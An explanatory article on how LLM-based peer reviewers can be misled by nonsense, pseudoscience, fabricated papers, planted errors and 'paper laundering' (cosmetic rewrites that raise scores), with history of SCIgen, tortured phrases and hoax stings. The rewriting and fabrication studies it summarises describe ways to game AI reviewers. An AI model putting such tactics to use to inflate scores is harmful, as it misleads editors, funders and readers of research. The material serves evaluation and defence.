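# AI reviewers and readers misled by fluent pseudoscientific text

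## AI reviewers and the kinds of text that can mislead them

An AI reviewer is a language model (LLM), or a system that runs on one, that reads a research paper or funding proposal and produces comments, a score or a recommendation. LLMs learn to predict text and can write fluent prose. Some conferences and funders are trying them out as reviewers, and many human reviewers already use them on their own initiative. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of AI-generated reviews at ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, at 21%. An AI reviewer can rate a false, invented or meaningless paper as sound if it reads like science. Experiments differ widely on how often this happens, partly because they give the systems very different texts and count different outcomes as failure.

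### What reviewing is for

ICMJE's *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, guidance from an international committee of medical journal editors, defines peer review as the critical assessment of a manuscript by experts who usually do not belong to the journal's staff. Review helps editors choose what to publish and often improves the way authors report their work. It is only partly a check on whether the work happened as described. Some journals have an independent statistician analyse a trial's data before accepting the paper, while others only ask authors to state whether outsiders can see the data. A reviewer therefore often judges a report of the research without seeing the research itself.

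Funders screen proposals because they receive more than their experts can read. Applications to 12 research funders rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). Carbonell Cortés and López-Verdeguer describe a pilot at the "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain in which an algorithm picks out immature proposals before peer review and suggests their removal to a human overseer. The British funder UKRI is starting more cautiously, with a trial that compares an AI system's conclusions about past applications with the decisions people made. A proposal mostly describes work not yet done, so reviewers have little data to check and rely even more heavily on the text.

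Literature synthesis begins after papers are in circulation. Its strictest form is the systematic review. In *Chapter I* of the handbook of Cochrane, a health-evidence organisation, Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues describe this as collecting the evidence that fits criteria set in advance in order to answer a specific question. The results inform health care decisions. Cochrane also recommends a systematic review before any new primary research, so that nobody repeats a study unnecessarily. A false paper included in a synthesis can therefore affect treatment, and can also persuade a funder that a question has already been settled.

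### How an AI reviewer works

The simplest AI reviewers convert a paper to plain text and send it to a language model with instructions. *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review* (2026) uses only the paper's text and a set of review guidelines as inputs. The instructions often include a scoring rubric. One rubric, in *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025), runs from 1 to 10, where 1 to 3 means fundamentally flawed, 6 or 7 means solid but not exceptional, and 10 means in the top 1% of papers. Under this rubric, most papers, even good ones, should score between 4 and 7. The model then returns a rating, written comments and a confidence score. The system that Baumann and colleagues tested takes a PDF and produces a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions and a rating, much like the form a human reviewer fills in.

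AI reviewers usually assess a paper in one pass. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) use the set-up they regard as the most practical, in which the models see only the submitted paper and cannot run experiments to verify it. AI reviewers may not even see the whole paper. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) tested systems that work from the text without the figures, and truncated papers that were longer than a model could handle well.

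More elaborate designs exist. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) sorts automated reviewers into four families:

- models with extra training on expert reviews;
- groups of models that divide the reviewing between them;
- models that learn to review through reinforcement learning, that is, from a reward signal;
- general models that simply follow a prompt.

The survey also describes a system that probes suspicious parts of a manuscript before writing its critique. Extra steps take time. Dycke and Gurevych dropped one multi-model system because a single review took between twenty minutes and two hours. Extra steps also do not supply missing evidence by themselves. For example, a group of models discussing a clinical trial still has no patient records unless somebody provides them.

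An AI judge, unlike an AI reviewer, is a language model that grades or classifies text inside an experiment. The two are easy to confuse because the same model can do both jobs. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) explicitly instructs its judge to rate the quality of a review, not the quality of the paper. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-5 as a judge to decide whether a review had raised concerns about integrity. A judge's mistakes directly affect the experiment's results. Dycke and Gurevych had a model insert errors into papers and an AI judge screen the edits. Human annotators then checked a sample and found that about 90% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness, so in roughly one case in ten, a reviewer that ignored the "error" may have been right.

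### Five kinds of input

To say that a paper "fooled" an AI reviewer can mean at least five things. The examples in the table are inventions.

| Kind of input | Example | What a check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense text | "The recursive enzyme normalises its own bandwidth, so every gradient becomes a lemma of the membrane." | The text alone |
| Pseudoscientific text | "Water that has stood beside quartz for an hour keeps a healing frequency, as the recovery of twelve patients proves." | Outside knowledge; sometimes the text is enough |
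| Fabricated paper | A paper reports that a new drug halved pain in 240 patients, but its authors never recruited anyone. | Usually data, code or answers from the authors |
| Real paper with a planted error | A researcher takes a paper whose table shows a 2% gain and changes the conclusion to claim 20%. | The text alone, or outside knowledge if the error is in the method |
| Sound paper with cosmetic rewriting | "Our method did better on four of five tests" becomes "Our method shows strong gains on four of five tests." | No scientific fault to find; only the earlier version reveals the change |

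Nonsense text is grammatical and uses technical vocabulary but makes no coherent claim. The best-known source is SCIgen, a 2005 program that assembles random computer science papers. Anyone who tries to follow the argument should find that there is none, although a reader from another field may blame their own ignorance. Software can catch some garbled text by matching phrases, but passing this check is very weak evidence that a paper makes sense. The Problematic Paper Screener searches 130 million papers every week for odd phrases such as "bosom peril" in place of "breast cancer" (The Conversation, *Problematic Paper Screener*, 2025).

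Pseudoscientific text presents a claim as science although neither evidence nor method supports it. The text may still be consistent. The quartz example has a visible weakness (twelve patients and no comparison group), but a more careful writer could hide it, and the reader would then need to know some physics to spot the problem. A language model should do fairly well here because it has learned a great deal of established knowledge, and Dycke and Gurevych list recall of background knowledge among these models' strengths.

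The text of a fabricated paper may contain no faults. The experiments it describes could have happened, and the numbers could be right. Outside knowledge sometimes helps. The Scientist's *Detection or Deception* describes tools by cancer researcher Jennifer Byrne and computer scientist Cyril Labbé that check whether the gene sequences in a paper are what its authors say they are, and whether its human cell lines are verifiable. But if a fabricator gets those details right, a reviewer has little left to look up, and repeating every experiment is slow and expensive.

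Medical trials suggest that false data can be hard to detect from a manuscript alone. Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, examined 526 trials submitted to the journal he edited for. He found false data in 44% of the 153 trials for which he had a spreadsheet of individual patient data, but in only 2% of the 373 for which he had just the manuscript and related documents. Selection could explain part of that gap, because the journal at first requested spreadsheets only from suspicious trials. However, 137 of the 153 spreadsheets date from after March 2019, when the journal had begun to request them routinely from the countries that submitted the most trials. Carlisle edited one trial through five revisions to publication before he received its spreadsheet, which contained copied segments.

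Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, re-examined 209 of the later submissions. In 35 of them the faults were bad enough to warrant retraction, and the journal had patient-level data for all 35. These trials all came from single centres and tended to have fewer authors, but no other feature reliably distinguished them. Nobody knows how many of the 71 trials without patient-level data had the same problems. Authors often provide data when asked, though. Of 68 later trials that Bramley (2024) studied in *Ask, and it shall be given you*, 53 had manuscripts that did not say whether data were available, yet 59 author groups provided data when an editor asked. Six groups reported errors in their own manuscripts after being asked.

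False data do not prove fabrication, because a publication can also contain impossible numbers through honest error. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* argues that only an investigation can establish the reason. Experiments on AI reviewers avoid this problem because the researchers know they invented the data.

A planted error is a flaw that researchers insert into a real paper to see whether a reviewer reacts, so they know exactly where it is. Whether the text reveals the error depends on its place in the argument. Dycke and Gurevych treat a paper as a hierarchy in which the method produces results, the results support conclusions and the conclusions jointly support a finding. Judging the method takes background knowledge, but judging whether the conclusions follow from the results mostly takes careful reading, so a lack of outside information doesn't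 excuse an AI reviewer that misses a break there. They also insist that soundness and convincingness are independent, and much of the trouble with fluent text arises because a paper can be convincing without being sound.

Cosmetic rewriting, which Baumann and colleagues call "paper laundering", raises a paper's score by changing its wording but not its science. The fault lies in the scoring, since the paper was sound before and remains so. In practice, rewrites do not always leave the science unchanged. Some of the automated rewrites in the study added interpretations that the papers' experiments did not support, and such an addition is a real error, whatever the purpose of the rewrite.

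### Three ways to fail

When a review leaves out a flaw, most people would say that the reviewer missed it, but an experiment shows only that the comments do not mention it. Reviews cannot list every concern, and a reviewer may write about a lack of novelty instead of a mistake in the method. Dycke and Gurevych therefore measured whether reviews on average became more negative, focused more on soundness or gave lower scores, rather than searching for one particular remark.

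A review can also name the fault and give the paper a good score anyway, a pattern that Jiang and colleagues call "concern-acceptance conflict". A human editor who reads the comments can still act on the warning, but a conference that sorts submissions by score would miss it. An experiment that records only scores will count such a review as a complete miss, even though this conflict calls for a rule that ties the score to the comments, whereas a missed fault calls for a better reviewer or more evidence.

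The remaining failure is to repeat a false result. A system that summarises the literature may state the result as fact to somebody who will never open the paper, without producing a score or recommendation that could be shown to be wrong. ICMJE warns reviewers that AI can produce authoritative-sounding output that is incorrect, incomplete or biased. The warning also applies to people who use literature tools, a much larger group, few of whom can check the output.

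### Why an acceptance rate needs a comparison

An AI reviewer's acceptance rate for fabricated papers means little without its acceptance rate for genuine ones. If it accepts 60% of both, its decisions give no information about whether a paper is fabricated. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 submissions, 50 of them fabricated. The reviewer would accept 30 fabricated papers and 570 genuine ones, so the fabricated share would stay at 5%. If it accepted only 30% of the genuine papers, it would accept 285 of them along with the same 30 fabricated ones, and the fabricated share would rise to about 9.5%. In general, the odds that an accepted paper is fabricated equal the odds before review multiplied by the ratio of the acceptance rate for fabricated papers to the rate for genuine ones.

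Most experiments count a review as a recommendation to accept if its score meets a threshold, but a threshold is only meaningful for the system it was set for. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) finds that scores from one system, AgentReview, fall mainly between 4 and 6, probably because its instructions forbid scores of 7 or higher before the authors have replied, except for outstanding papers. On ICLR 2026 submissions, Baumann and colleagues report a mean score of 7.3 from a GPT reviewer and 6.1 from a Claude reviewer, against 4.3 from humans. With a threshold of 7, AgentReview would reject almost every paper, good or bad, while the GPT reviewer would accept a paper that received its mean score. To account for such differences, Jiang and colleagues first ran their reviewers on 200 real submissions, then chose the threshold that came closest to reproducing the conference's actual acceptance rate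 of 31.73%.

An AI reviewer's warnings, like its scores, need to be compared across fabricated and real papers. When Jiang and colleagues asked o3, an OpenAI model, to look only for fabrication, it flagged 98% of the fabricated papers and 84% of the real ones.

Human reviewers usually work from the same manuscript as an AI reviewer and are far from reliable. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes an experiment in which a journal sent 607 reviewers three papers with nine major errors added to each. They found 2.6 on average. *Keep calm and carry on* identifies them as reviewers for the *BMJ* and gives averages of between 2.58 and about 3 for the three papers. An AI reviewer that finds three errors out of nine would therefore do about as well as these reviewers, though its score would look poor without the comparison.

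For planted errors and cosmetic rewriting, the natural comparison is the same paper before the change, but this is not quite enough because an AI reviewer may write a noticeably different review even after a change that should not matter. Dycke and Gurevych therefore also made harmless versions of each paper, for instance by changing American spelling to British or moving captions to the end, and tested whether a real error changed the reviews more than those edits did.

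## Hoax papers and machine-generated papers before language models

People submitted deliberately worthless papers to journals and conferences long before language models could write them. In the best-known case, the Sokal affair of 1996, the physicist Alan Sokal wrote a nonsense article, got it published in *Social Text*, a journal of postmodern cultural studies, and then revealed the hoax. SCIgen, a program created by three MIT students, later made it possible to generate such papers on demand, and within a few years other people were using it to publish nonsense as real research. Researchers then built software that detected SCIgen papers well, for reasons that mostly do not apply to text from a language model.

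### How SCIgen builds a paper

SCIgen uses a context-free grammar, which is a set of rules for replacing placeholders with words, with further placeholders, or with both. Nate Eldredge, who wrote a version for mathematics called Mathgen, describes the process as filling the blanks of a template with pieces of text that can contain more blanks. Four rules are enough for a toy version (a vertical bar separates the options):

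- SENTENCE → Many PEOPLE would agree that, had it not been for THING, the ACT of THING might never have occurred.
- PEOPLE → biologists | cryptographers | theorists
- ACT → simulation | refinement | emulation
- THING → compilers | hash tables | the ACT of THING

The program starts with SENTENCE and picks options at random until no placeholders remain:

1. SENTENCE becomes the template in the first rule.
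2. PEOPLE becomes "cryptographers".
3. The first THING becomes "the ACT of THING", and these two new placeholders become "simulation" and "compilers".
4. The remaining ACT becomes "refinement" and the remaining THING becomes "hash tables".

The result is the sentence "Many cryptographers would agree that, had it not been for the simulation of compilers, the refinement of hash tables might never have occurred."

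The sentence is grammatical because all the options for a placeholder are the same kind of phrase, but it means nothing because the program chose each phrase separately. "Context-free" means that the options for a placeholder do not depend on the words around it. The program picked "compilers" without regard to "hash tables", yet in the sentence one development depends on the other. Swapping the two would reverse this supposed history, and the grammar allows either order. Even without the last option for THING, the grammar can produce 36 different sentences, none of them based on evidence or thought.

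The first rule is close to one of the opening templates that Labbé, Labbé and Portet list in *Detection of computer generated papers in scientific literature*. The real grammar is much larger and produces a whole paper, from title and abstract to bibliography, with graphs and formulas. Labbé and colleagues point out that people wrote many of the fragments by hand, which makes the text look natural.

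### From prank to fraud

Jeremy Stribling, Dan Aguayo and Max Krohn built SCIgen in a week or two between class projects, according to MIT News' *How three MIT students fooled the world of scientific journals*. They wanted to get back at organisers who spammed researchers with calls for papers. In April 2005 the World Multiconference on Systemics, Cybernetics and Informatics (WMSCI) accepted their paper, "Rooter: A Methodology for the Typical Unification of Access Points and Redundancy". The conference accepted it without review, so the hoax doesn't show whether a reviewer would have been fooled.

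When the students revealed the hoax, WMSCI withdrew their invitation. The students raised $2,500, went to Orlando anyway, rented a room inside the conference venue and gave randomly generated talks while wearing fake moustaches. The IEEE, a professional organisation for engineers, stopped sponsoring the conference.

In 2008 a SCIgen paper did get past a reviewer. Someone using the name Herbert Schlangemann submitted it to a conference in Wuhan that the IEEE co-sponsored, and the organisers accepted it and invited the fictional author to chair a session. The reviewer repeated some of the paper's nonsense as findings and gave the generic advice to organise the ideas more logically.

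In 2010, Cyril Labbé, a computer scientist in Grenoble, used SCIgen to inflate citation counts. Nature's *Publishers withdraw more than 120 gibberish papers* (2014) describes how he created 102 papers by an invented author, Ike Antkare, and got Google Scholar to index them. Antkare reached an h-index of 94, meaning that 94 of his papers had at least 94 citations each, and became the 21st most highly cited scientist in the world. The papers cited one another, and if each of 100 papers cites the other 99, each has 99 citations.

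Labbé also found SCIgen papers that nobody had admitted to submitting. Over two years he catalogued them in more than 30 conference proceedings published between 2008 and 2013. In February 2014 Springer and the IEEE said they were removing more than 120 papers, 16 from Springer and over 100 from the IEEE. The IEEE had already removed 85 others without announcing it. Springer confirmed that its proceedings had been peer reviewed. The IEEE would not say whether the conferences were supposed to review their papers.

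At the time, nobody knew why people had submitted them. One listed author told Nature that he first heard of his paper when the conference organisers contacted his university. Richard Van Noorden, who reported the story, reasoned that the papers could not be attempts to expose weak reviewing, because a prankster would have revealed the trick. In 2021, Guillaume Cabanac and Labbé published stronger evidence of fraud in *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature*. They found that somebody had edited the bibliographies of some SCIgen papers to include genuine references. Such references raise the citation counts of the people cited, which suggests that these papers were not jokes.

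### Finding generated papers by their vocabulary

The method behind the 2014 withdrawals, from Labbé and Labbé's *Duplicate and fake publications in the scientific literature*, compares how often two texts use each word. For texts A and B of equal length, the distance is

D(A, B) = Σ |a(w) − b(w)| ÷ (M + N)

where a(w) and b(w) are the numbers of times the word w occurs in A and B, M and N are the lengths of the texts in words, and the sum covers every word that occurs in either. If one text is longer, the method first scales its counts down. The distance is 0 if the texts use the same words equally often and 1 if they have no words in common.

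The toy sentence above has 23 words. If "biologists" replaces "cryptographers" and "emulation" replaces "simulation", each change adds 2 to the sum, so the distance is 4 ÷ 46, or about 0.09. Two SCIgen papers are also close together because the fixed parts of the templates recur. Labbé and colleagues found an average distance of 0.62 between SCIgen papers and genuine computer science papers, so on average a SCIgen paper and a genuine one shared only about 38% of their words.

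A single cut-off would still misclassify some papers. In *Measuring Global Similarity between Texts*, Fahrenberg, Biondi and colleagues (2014) compared 42 genuine papers with eight generated ones. Distances on the word-count measure ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 between two genuine papers and from 0.44 to 0.58 between a genuine paper and a generated one, so a distance of 0.5 could occur in either kind of pair. Both teams therefore used hierarchical clustering, which joins the two closest texts into a group, then the next closest texts or groups, until everything is in one tree. SCIgen papers join one another early and form their own branch.

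Labbé and colleagues compare SCIgen to a single author who always writes about the same subject. In 10,000 words, it used an average of 1,539 different words, while real computer science papers used 2,178. Its sentences were also shorter and more uniform. Springer funded further work by Labbé's team and in March 2015 announced a detector for publishers, described in *SciDetect discovers fake scientific papers* (2015). By then, Springer had found 18 SCIgen articles among its own publications.

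The measure ignores word order. If "compilers" and "hash tables" are swapped in the toy sentence, the distance between the two versions is 0, although they mean opposite things. Fahrenberg and colleagues improved on this by also comparing longer runs of words. When they weighted long runs heavily, distances ranged from 0.81 to 0.86 between two generated papers and from 0.86 to 0.90 between two genuine ones, so the ranges barely overlapped. But the method still compares wording. In a second experiment, the software put two genuine papers in a cluster of their own because a conversion error had turned their text into strings of vowels.

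### Finding them by phrases the grammar must produce

Comparing word counts requires the full text of every paper, and Labbé could not download everything in the subscription databases. Using a search engine that has already indexed the texts avoids this problem. *The 'Problematic Paper Screener' automatically selects suspect publications for post-publication (re)assessment* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2022) describes sending "fingerprint-queries" to the academic search engine Dimensions. For generated papers, a fingerprint is a sequence of words from the grammar. Every sentence from the toy grammar, for example, contains both "would agree that, had it not been for" and "might never have occurred".

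That pair is one of 257 fingerprints for SCIgen in the Problematic Paper Screener's *Fingerprints used to Screen the Scientific Literature*, and it retrieves 53 papers. Another fingerprint, which retrieves 68, comes from a joke in SCIgen's grammar, a sentence in which the data prove that "four years of hard work were wasted on this project". A reviewer would not have needed any expertise to question that sentence.

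In their 2021 survey, Cabanac and Labbé used phrase searches to find 243 SCIgen papers from 19 publishers. Publishers had formally retracted 12 and silently removed 34. They were still distributing the other 197, and sometimes selling them, without any warning. Cabanac and Labbé estimated that SCIgen papers make up 75 of every million papers in information and computing sciences. About one in six papers the detector flagged was a false alarm (83.6% precision), so a person had to check the results. The screener's makers reported in The Conversation that they had found more than 280 SCIgen papers by early 2025, and that some were still in circulation.

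### Tortured phrases

Fraudsters can also start from real papers. Copying a published passage word for word would alert plagiarism software, so some use programs that replace words with synonyms, as CNRS News explains. These programs do not recognise technical terms. "Kidney failure" becomes "kidney disappointment", for example. Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021), in *Tortured phrases*, gave the results their name and collected many examples:

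| Tortured phrase | Standard term |
|---|---|
| counterfeit consciousness | artificial intelligence |
| profound neural organization | deep neural network |
| flag to clamor | signal to noise |
| haze figuring | cloud computing |
| irregular timberland | random forest |
| motor vitality | kinetic energy |

Tortured phrases and SCIgen phrases are evidence of different problems. A passage containing a tortured phrase may once have been sound science that somebody copied and disguised. But a specialist would be unlikely to write "flag to clamor", and a specialist reviewer should question it, so its appearance in print suggests that nobody competent read the text closely.

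Cabanac and two colleagues found more articles containing the phrases in Elsevier's *Microprocessors and Microsystems* than in any other venue. The journal's median time from submission to acceptance fell from 108 days in the volumes from early 2020 to 25 days in those from early 2021, while the number of articles nearly tripled. Large blocks of papers also had almost identical submission, revision and acceptance dates. None of this proves fraud in any particular paper, and the three researchers called for an investigation.

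In October 2021 the screener searched for 276 tortured phrases and had found 1,694 papers. Its list now has more than 6,500 phrases, and by early 2025 nearly 19,000 papers contained at least five of them. A single match is weak evidence, since a phrase like "enormous information" can be innocent. The Problematic Paper Screener's *'Tortured Phrases' Detector* therefore displays only papers with at least five matches or one obvious one, which are about 3% of all papers with a match. Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues compared the screener with a stand-alone program in *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*. They examined 200 results and counted 100 correct detections, 48 false positives (mostly from indexing and query problems) and 52 misses.

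### Bohannon's sting and the missing control group

John Bohannon, a correspondent for *Science*, ran a much larger hoax in 2013 and published it as *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?* Between January and August he submitted fake papers to 304 journals that charge authors a fee and make their articles free to read. Like the SCIgen students, he used a template with blanks. Each paper reported that a molecule from a lichen slowed the growth of a type of cancer cell, and a program filled in the molecule, the lichen species and the cell type. The authors and their institutions were also fictitious. Unlike a SCIgen paper, each paper made a coherent claim, but its data did not support that claim. Bohannon intended the flaws to be so obvious that any competent reviewer would reject the paper.

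When he ended the experiment, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it. Another 20 were still reviewing it and 29 had not responded. Overall, 52% of the journals accepted the paper, or 62% of those that reached a decision.

These figures mix bad reviewing with no reviewing at all. Only 106 journals showed any sign of having reviewed the paper, and at about two thirds of them the reviews missed every scientific flaw. At the other 36, the comments mentioned a scientific problem, but editors at 16 of those journals accepted the paper anyway.

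Bohannon did not send the paper to subscription journals, because their reviews would have taken too long. Michael Eisen, a co-founder of the open-access publisher PLOS, objected that testing only open-access journals suggested that they were worse than the rest. Bohannon replied that this was shooting the messenger. Eisen was right that without a control group of subscription journals, the results cannot show whether charging authors leads to worse reviewing. Labbé's discoveries give some reason to doubt that it does. The SCIgen papers that publishers withdrew in 2014 had all appeared in subscription products, although these were conference proceedings rather than journals.

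Bohannon chose journals for the sting from the Directory of Open Access Journals and from the librarian Jeffrey Beall's list of suspected "predatory" publishers. Among publishers that completed the process, 82% of those on Beall's list accepted the paper, compared with 45% of those in the directory. Both groups received essentially the same paper, so this is fairly good evidence that publishers on Beall's list tended to have weaker checks. The list was far from perfect, since 18% of the publishers on it rejected the paper.

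### What a sting can and cannot establish

One accepted hoax paper is enough to prove that a venue did not check that paper properly, but it does not show how often checking fails. Hoaxers tend to choose venues they already distrust, as the SCIgen students did, and rejected hoaxes rarely make the news. The same problem affects later hoaxes on AI systems, such as the invented disease bixonimania.

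Counting published nonsense papers doesn't show how often reviewers and editors miss them, because nobody knows how many were submitted. If the 243 SCIgen papers in the 2021 survey came from 300 submissions, reviewers and editors missed 81% of them. If they came from 24,300, the figure is 1%. Bohannon knew how many papers he had sent, so his sting was far more informative than most, although he sent no sound paper for comparison.

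### Why the detectors do not carry over to language models

The phrase searches work because every SCIgen paper must include some of the program's fixed stock of text. A language model generates each word based on the words before it and can express the same point in countless ways, so there are no compulsory sentences to search for. *A Benchmark Corpus for the Detection of Automatically Generated Text* (2022) notes that Cabanac and Labbé's approach can detect only papers generated from a grammar. Tortured phrases are also a poor guide here, because a capable language model is unlikely to replace a standard term such as "breast cancer" with an odd synonym.

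Comparing vocabulary can also fail to detect text from a language model, because the model learns from human writing which words occur together and how common they are. This problem had already appeared with Markov chains, much cruder programs that choose each word according to which words followed the previous few in a collection of real text. Labbé and colleagues tested two texts from a Markov chain trained on President Obama's State of the Union addresses. Any reader can see that the texts are gibberish, but the clustering software grouped them with the real speeches. The researchers called this an obvious limitation of existing detectors, including their own, because such methods count words and ignore meaning.

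Two texts are a small sample, and the result does not always hold. Fahrenberg and colleagues used a different clustering method to separate 50 papers generated by Markov chains from 97 genuine ones. However, all 50 drew on the same 42 source papers, which probably gave them a recognisable shared vocabulary. A language model learns from far more varied text.

Researchers can instead train a classifier to estimate whether a language model wrote a text. In 2021, Cabanac and colleagues used a detector that OpenAI had built for its early model GPT-2, and it flagged a higher share of abstracts in *Microprocessors and Microsystems* than in the comparison sets. OpenAI reported about 95% accuracy but no false-positive rate, the share of human-written texts that a detector wrongly flags, so it is difficult to say how many of the flagged abstracts people had written.

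Even a perfect classifier of this kind would identify only who or what wrote a paper. That was enough for SCIgen, because everything the program writes is nonsense. A language model can help a researcher describe a real experiment, but it can also write a coherent paper about an experiment that never took place. An AI reviewer therefore has to decide whether a paper is good scholarship, which *Algorithmic Detection of Computer Generated Text* (2010) describes as the most general task. The paper contrasts this with software that looks for SCIgen's quirks, which is almost trivial to write but has little use elsewhere.

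## Tests with short nonsense and pseudoscientific claims

A hoax can show that a reviewer accepted nonsense, but it rarely shows why, because too many features of a whole paper could have influenced the reviewer. Psychologists have studied why people accept nonsense using texts of a sentence or a paragraph, in which it is easier to change one feature at a time. More recently, researchers have given similar texts to language models.

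### How people judge nonsense

In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) asked people to rate sentences such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". The sentences came from websites that randomly combine vague buzzwords into grammatical sentences, much as SCIgen does with computing terms. In the first study, 279 undergraduates rated ten of these sentences on a scale from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound). The mean rating was 2.6, and 27% of the students had a personal average above 3, the point labelled "fairly profound".

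The third study added other sentences for comparison. Its 114 participants gave an average rating of 2.72 to a mixture of random nonsense and vague tweets by Deepak Chopra, who writes about alternative medicine. They gave 3.05 to motivational quotations and 1.44 to mundane statements such as "Newborn babies require constant attention". People who did better on a test of common reasoning errors rated the mixture lower, but their test results had no clear link to their ratings of the quotations, which suggests that they were not simply harder to impress.

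Pennycook and his co-authors propose two reasons why someone might find nonsense profound. Some people may be inclined to find meaning in any statement, and some may fail to notice that a particular statement needs a closer look. They found signs of both. For example, 22 participants gave unusually high ratings even to the mundane statements, and they also rated the nonsense higher than the other participants did.

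*The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) used text closer to what a reviewer sees. Eriksson recruited 200 American adults online who reported having a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. Each rated the quality of two abstracts from published papers, one about food sharing among foragers and the other about job seekers with criminal records. One abstract, chosen at random, ended with an extra sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The symbols in the equation didn't match anything mentioned in either abstract.

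| Field of degree | Participants | Average rating advantage from the equation (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |
| All | 200 | +4.7 |

The overall effect is statistically significant but modest relative to the variation between participants, whose rating advantage had a standard deviation of 21 points. The equation raised ratings at least as much among the most experienced participants, who had read more than 100 research reports, as among those who had read 10 to 100. Eriksson suspects that mathematical training explains the difference between fields, but he did not test this, and the groups may differ in other ways.

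In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) gave descriptions of psychological phenomena to untrained adults, students in a neuroscience course and neuroscience experts. Each description was followed by a good or bad explanation, and some explanations included neuroscience that had no bearing on their logic. All three groups preferred the good explanations. According to The New Atlantis, the untrained adults and the students also found explanations more satisfying when they contained the irrelevant neuroscience, but the experts did not. The effect was particularly striking for bad explanations.

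Later studies have replicated the effect. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) ran four experiments with 385 college students and found that superfluous neuroscience made both good and circular explanations seem better. Pictures of brain scans had no effect beyond that of the text. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (2015) lists two further papers with the same result.

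A language model has been trained on far more neuroscience and mathematics than the students in these experiments have read. If knowledge of the subject is what protects people, a model might be expected to respond like an expert.

### Early models and pseudo-profound sentences

An early test gave little support to that idea. In *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 and five other models sentences from the 2015 study and the same rating scale. They report an average rating of 3.70 for the pseudo-profound sentences, compared with 2.56 from people. Tk-Instruct was the only model that did not overrate the nonsense, but it also underrated the motivational quotations.

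These models are now long out of date, but the pattern of their errors is still useful. GPT-4 overrated mundane, motivational and pseudo-profound sentences by similar amounts, while Flan-T5 and Vicuna overrated only the nonsense. If an AI reviewer overrates everything by a similar amount, a conference could correct for this by raising the acceptance threshold. But if the reviewer overrates only nonsense, a threshold high enough to exclude it would also reject sound papers.

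Including one or three examples in the prompt lowered GPT-4's ratings of the nonsense to about the human level and did not significantly change its ratings of the other sentences, so GPT-4 could evidently tell them apart once it had an example. Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning made no difference. This is weak evidence that reasoning doesn't help, because the researchers limited the models' answers to a single token (a word or piece of a word), so the models could not write out any reasoning.

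The human baseline is also weaker than it looks. Herrera-Berg and colleagues treat any rating below 3 as a judgment that a sentence is not profound, so they count the human score of 2.56 as a success. Pennycook and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion from an average of 2.6. On their scale a 2 already means "somewhat profound", and they wrote that participants had largely failed to detect the nonsense. The models did worse than people under both interpretations, but most of the people had not seen through the sentences either.

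### Questions that make no sense

Peter Gostev's *BullshitBench v2* tests how models respond to incoherent questions. It has 100 questions, 40 about software and 15 each about finance, law, medicine and physics. They use real terminology and 13 techniques for making nonsense sound plausible, such as referring to a nonexistent framework. In one question, quoted in AI Productivity's *Claude Dominates "Bullshit Benchmark"*, the user asks the model to divide the variance in a company's quarterly EBITDA, a measure of profit, between "the font weight of your invoice templates" and "the color palette of your financial dashboards".

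Three AI judges (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) grade each response:

- clear pushback, worth 2 points, if the model plainly rejects the premise;
- partial challenge, worth 1 point, if it points out problems but still works with the premise;
- accepted nonsense, worth 0 points, if it treats the question as valid.

The final score is the average of the three grades.

Arena, a platform that ranks AI models, reported results for 88 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting. The share of clear pushback ranged from 2% for GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Large to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Other recent Anthropic models were close to the top. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 reached 78%, while the best results for OpenAI and Google were both 48%. Larger models tended to score higher, but size explains only part of the spread. DeepSeek V3.2 is considerably larger than Qwen 3.5 but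 scored 13%.

Much of the improvement is recent. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every vendor accepted nonsense at least half the time until the third quarter of 2025. The newest result in Gostev's change log, from May 2026, is for GPT-5.5 chat, which clearly pushed back on 34 of 100 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. Its score is 34% on the headline measure, which counts only clear pushback, compared with 48% for GPT-5.4. Counting partial challenges as well would raise GPT-5.5 chat's score to 73%.

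Arena found no reliable link between how much a model reasoned and how often it clearly pushed back. In several model families, the score fell when reasoning was turned on.

### Noticing a problem and objecting to it

In *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique*, Ashita Orbis analysed 8,000 of the published responses and argues that the benchmark rewards a blunt style of refusal as well as detection of nonsense. The judges are told to give no points to a model that recognises the nonsense but treats it as a metaphor and answers anyway. For example, all three judges gave Gemini 2.0 Flash zero for a response that said "fiduciary intensity" was not a standard legal term, then constructed a scoring system for it.

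Orbis searched the 3,242 responses graded as accepted nonsense for explicit phrases such as "not a real concept" and found them in 194, or 6%. The search relied on matching phrases, so the figure is approximate.

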